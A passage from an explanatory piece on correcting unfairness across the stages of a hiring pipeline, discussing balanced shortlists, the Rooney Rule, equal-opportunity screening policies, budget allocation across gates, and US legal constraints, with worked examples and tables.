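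If the two gates' scores were unrelated, the first gate would also remove people who would have done well at the last. Correcting only the last gate would then leave the cumulative ratio at 0.76. An employer can use shadow scores or a random pass-through to find out which case it is closer to. If hardly any of the rejected B candidates would pass the later gates, correcting the early gate will add few hires.

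### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hires

Many employers act early by balancing the shortlist. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) examines a rule that makes a screening model shortlist equal numbers of men and women, however many of each applied. When fewer women than men apply, the rule goes further than demographic parity.

In their model, men's and women's scores have the same distribution and the manager applies one standard to everyone. Because fewer women apply, the screening model has to use a lower cutoff for women to make them half the shortlist. The shortlisted women therefore have lower screening scores on average than the shortlisted men. If the manager's criteria match the screening model's, the women will also look weaker to the manager.

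Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the model shortlists 105 of each, and the manager hires the 50 they rate highest. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

| Correlation of model's and manager's scores | Expected women hired, of 50 | Women's pass rate ÷ men's, shortlist to hire | Women's hiring rate ÷ men's, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 0.71 | 1.65 |
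| 1 | 15 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

When the scores are identical, the balanced shortlist does not change who is hired, because everyone the manager hires would have made an ordinary shortlist. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the manager's gate fails the four-fifths rule even though the manager is unbiased. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that people may blame the manager for such a gap and lose trust in the policy.

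Women are 41% of hires in the middle row, but the last column shows that a woman who applied was 1.65 times as likely to be hired as a man who applied, so the policy has not clearly failed. When the groups apply in unequal numbers, a balanced workforce and equal chances for applicants are different goals, and an employer has to decide which it is pursuing before it can say that a gate needs correcting.

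To estimate the effect in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 vacancies at eight US technology companies. A typical vacancy drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the screen, seven passed the first interview and two received offers. Because the records contained decisions but no scores, the researchers trained one language model to predict screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict managers' decisions after the first interview. They then simulated a balanced shortlist for vacancies where women were a minority of applicants.

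| Job category | Correlation of scores | Women among applicants | Women among finalists with a balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.44 | 36% | 44% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| All categories | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

The researchers attribute the differences between jobs mainly to the correlation. The table only partly supports this, since finance and legal jobs have quite different correlations but almost the same results. Engineering has the lowest share of women among finalists largely because it has the lowest share among applicants. Across 254 individual vacancies, however, women's share of finalists fell as the correlation rose.

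None of the eight companies tried the policy as part of the study. The correlation is also uncertain, because both language models worked from the same résumés, while real managers also learned from interviews. The managers' judgements may have differed more from the screen than these figures suggest. If so, a balanced shortlist would work better.

Their proposed remedy still shortlists men and women in equal numbers, but chooses those whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, it led to a higher share of women among hires than the other six screening methods they compared, with little loss of quality. The quality result depends on artificial scores because the companies' data did not include job performance.

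They also advise an employer choosing between two equally accurate screening models to take the one whose scores are less similar to its managers' scores. Two different assessments of a candidate contain more information than two similar ones, so this should also improve the quality of hires. But their main model assumes that neither gate is biased. If both gates mark women down, the two biases compound more when the scores are less similar, as in the earlier two-gate example. An employer should check both gates for bias before making them less alike.

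Parasurama and Ipeirotis foresee two other difficulties. Managers often want software that copies their judgement, and previously unbiased managers might start to doubt the women on a shortlist if they know a rule required it to be balanced.

### Interview quotas when the early information is poor

The best-known shortlist policy is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2003. It originally required teams to interview at least one candidate from a racial minority for each head-coaching vacancy. By 2023, 56% of companies in the S&P 500 reported a similar policy for senior posts. The results in football have been poor. Between 2015 and 2022, Black candidates had about a third of the interviews but got only eight of 56 jobs.

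Discrimination at the hiring stage could explain those figures. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, set discrimination aside and ask whether such a rule could disappoint even if employers were fully rational and unbiased. Their model has two equally large groups, $m$ and $w$, whose members are equally good on average and equally varied. A candidate's value to the employer is

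$$v = a + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is a score known before the interview and $\varepsilon$ is what the interview reveals. The early score captures more of the differences between members of $m$, and the interview reveals more about members of $w$. If the employer could interview everyone, it would hire equally from both groups. But it has a limited number of interviews, and the people in $w$ who would do best in one are harder to spot beforehand.

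Suppose $v$ has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and $a$ has a standard deviation of 0.8 in group $m$ and 0.6 in group $w$. The employer interviews the top 10% of each group by early score and hires everyone whose value turns out to be above 1.5. It hires 43% of the interviewees from $m$ and 29% of those from $w$, a ratio of 0.68. Requiring half the interviews to go to $w$ would change nothing here, because the employer would already gain slightly by interviewing a few more people from $w$ than from $m$. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that an employer may choose to interview more people from $w$ than from $m$ and still hire fewer from $w$.

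When the rule does change who gets an interview, borderline candidates in $m$ lose places to borderline candidates in $w$. Strong candidates in both groups benefit too, because they face weaker competition.

The rule can backfire when employers compete. Suppose all candidates prefer the same company, and only that company adopts the rule. The company drops some borderline candidates from $m$, who become easier for a second company to hire. The second company interviews them in place of its own borderline candidates from $w$. In some of the researchers' examples, the two companies together hire fewer people from $w$ than they would without the rule.

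The rule does better in other models. As Farajollahzadeh and colleagues recount, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2018) studied a committee that consistently underrates one group. Requiring the committee to pick at least one member of that group can improve both diversity and the quality of those chosen, because the rule counteracts the underrating. Kim and colleagues (2025) combined bias with noisy information and found that intervening at the first stage worked better than intervening at the second. But the employer in their model pays a fixed cost for each candidate and has no limit on places.

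The choice of remedy therefore depends on why the early gate loses people. If evaluators underrate a group, a quota can recover good candidates they would have missed. If the early information about a group is poor, a quota gets more of its members interviewed without identifying the best ones, and the employer would do better to improve that information or interview more people. AI makes it cheaper to interview more people, but this only helps if AI interviews reveal as much about candidates as interviews do in the model. The assumption that early scores are less informative about the disadvantaged group also needs checking in each pipeline, because the evidence Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite for it comes mostly from school and university admission tests.

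### Equal opportunity with the gates left as they are

Redesigning a test is often slow and expensive, so Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, keep the tests fixed and change only who moves on after each one. They require equal opportunity for reaching a final interview, which is costly but accurately shows who is qualified. Under that constraint, they first maximise precision, the share of interviewees who are qualified.

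In their simplest example, a test passes every qualified member of group A, 80% of the qualified members of group B, and half of the unqualified people in each group. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply and half are qualified.

| Who gets an interview | Qualified from A | Qualified from B | Unqualified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | 500 | 400 | 500 | 64.3% |
| Everyone from B who passes, and a random 80% of those from A | 400 | 400 | 450 | 64.0% |
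| Everyone from A who passes, and all of B | 500 | 500 | 750 | 57.1% |

The second and third policies both satisfy equal opportunity. Blum and colleagues prove that the second has the highest possible precision. They call it the *opportunity ratio* policy, because it advances each group's successful candidates at a rate inversely proportional to the pass rate of the group's qualified members. With several tests, the employer multiplies these pass rates together, adjusts once after the first test, and relies on the results of the remaining tests.

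The policy achieves equality by turning away 100 qualified members of A at random, without interviewing any additional qualified members of B. An employer with plenty of applicants may not mind, but the people turned away would. The third policy avoids turning them away but requires 500 more interviews than the second.

Adjusting at every gate instead of only the first gives the same precision but may let fewer qualified people through. By contrast, Emelianov and colleagues measured a loss of precision from local fairness in a model where the final selection rate was fixed.

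When Blum and colleagues also count how many qualified people reach the interview, the best correction may be to let a group skip a gate. Suppose the first test passes 75% of qualified and no unqualified members of group A, but 50% of qualified and 25% of unqualified members of group B. The second test has the same pass rates with the groups reversed. If each group takes only the test that is more accurate for it, 75% of the qualified people in each group reach the interview and nobody unqualified does. If everyone must pass both tests, only 37.5% of qualified people reach it.

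To use this method, an employer must know each applicant's group and how often qualified and unqualified members of each group pass every test. To estimate those rates, it would have to know which of the applicants it rejected were qualified. The model also assumes that a candidate's chance of passing a test depends only on their group and whether they are qualified, not on how they did on earlier tests. If two tests share the same weaknesses, that assumption fails, and a single adjustment at the start would be the wrong size.

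The researchers also considered rules that ignore group membership. The best of these can perform much worse than the best rules that use it, and in some cases the only one that satisfies equal opportunity is to skip every test.

### Dividing a budget among the gates

Corrections cost money, and an employer may have to choose between them. In *Pipeline Interventions*, Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues (2020) model people who start in different positions and move through several stages, such as schools, colleges and jobs, with a given probability of reaching each position at the next stage. A planner with a fixed budget can change these probabilities, and in the basic version the cost is proportional to the size of the change.

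If the planner maximises the average outcome, the money tends to go to the majority because it has more members. The researchers therefore also consider maximising the expected outcome of the worst-off starting group. They provide methods that come close to the best plan when each stage has few positions, and prove that even approximating the best plan is computationally intractable when there are many. A hiring pipeline with two groups is simple enough to avoid this intractability.

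In the pipeline with 315 hires from B, under the basic cost rule, raising B's pass rate by one percentage point would add 8.4 hires at the résumé screen or the final interview, 7.9 at the shortlist and 5.6 at the AI interview. The gain is largest where B's pass rate is lowest. The gain at the shortlist is therefore almost as large as at the two gates with low ratios, even though the shortlist's own stage ratio is exactly 1.0.

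However, raising the pass rate by one percentage point takes different resources at different gates. At the résumé screen, it means passing 100 more people, which leads to 100 more AI interviews and about 22 more final interviews. At the final interview, it means changing about eight decisions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues allow for different costs in an extension and note that interventions often become more expensive at later stages. That is plausible for education, where a university may have to make up for years of poor schooling. In hiring, a late correction can cost less than an early one if the unfairly rejected candidates are still in the pool.

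The calculation also assumes that the extra people who pass one gate do as well at the next as those already passing. Blum and colleagues make the same simplification, and the balanced-shortlist model shows how it can fail. An employer can use the figures to decide which corrections to test first, and then replay the pipeline to see how many hires each one would add.

### Adjusting for groups or changing the gate for everyone

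Most of the methods above treat candidates differently by group. Supporters can cite the results of Blum and colleagues, and the earlier proof by Cohen, Lipton and Mansour that one decision rule can't equalise outcomes when tests are noisier for one group. Opponents object that a candidate can lose an interview to someone with a lower score because of their sex or race. The dispute is partly about whether the score is a fair measure. If a model marks women down by 0.3, a lower cutoff for women holds them to the same standard as men. If the scores are accurate and fewer women applied, that lower cutoff gives women an advantage.

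US law restricts such adjustments whichever case applies. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe balanced shortlists as a softer alternative to hiring quotas, which the law forbids, but their rule sets separate cutoffs for men and women. If an employer used it, a court might treat the model's score as an employment-related test.

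*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what employers can do after seeing the results. The city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all of those who qualified for promotion were white. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) describe a hiring paradox in which employers can face legal action both for leaving an imbalance alone and for trying to correct it. Their examples are the disputes that Microsoft and Wells Fargo had with the Labor Department's office for federal contractors. They argue that employers can lawfully resolve the paradox by taking account of bias in evaluations. The federal retreat from disparate impact has since reduced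 the legal risk of leaving an imbalance alone more than the risk of trying to correct it.

The Court in *Ricci* allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by comparing several versions of a screening model on past applicants, then applying one version with one cutoff to everyone in the next round, than by changing the scores afterwards.

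In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu studied hiring in Brazil's public sector from 1980 to 2020, using data from more than 35 million government documents. Reforms that limited evaluators' discretion or added impartial screening tools reduced the gender gap in hiring by a third. Reforms that only removed subjective stages did not help, because the loss of useful information about candidates outweighed the reduction in bias. Dropping a biased interview may therefore achieve less than making it more structured. Men on more gender-balanced committees also became more favourable to women in the subjective stages, so changing a committee's membership can also help.

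Some faults lie outside the scoring. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) examined real hiring processes step by step and listed where unfairness could enter. The hazards at one organisation included favouring internal candidates, the choice of recruitment channels, tired reviewers and the order in which they read files. One proposed safeguard requires a human-resources officer who isn't involved in a hire to document the reasons for bypassing the normal procedure. These fixes apply to everyone equally. The paper lists possible causes but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

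Employers can also widen the pool, as in the faculty projections, where recruiting more women raised their share of professors more than closing the gap in attrition did. However, this does not remove bias at later gates. Equality Action Center (2025) describes a company where men of colour made up 39% of applicants but received 11% of job offers, while white men made up 42% of applicants and received 70% of offers. The company recruited from more networks and raised men of colour's share of applicants by eight points. If the new applicants had fared no better than earlier ones and had displaced only white men, men of colour's share of offers would have risen only to about 15%. The center reports that the later bias remained and that the company also needed to train its hiring managers.

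Equality Action Center's *Hiring and Recruiting Full Toolkit* (2025) advises employers to use the pattern in their data to decide where to intervene, and to examine the data again afterwards. The second measurement should cover every gate after the one that changed, because their candidate pools will have changed too. If the stage ratio falls at the next gate, the correction may have let through candidates whom that gate would also have rejected before the change, or the gate's evaluators may have started to resist the change. Only the first explanation is consistent with evaluators still giving the same files the same scores.
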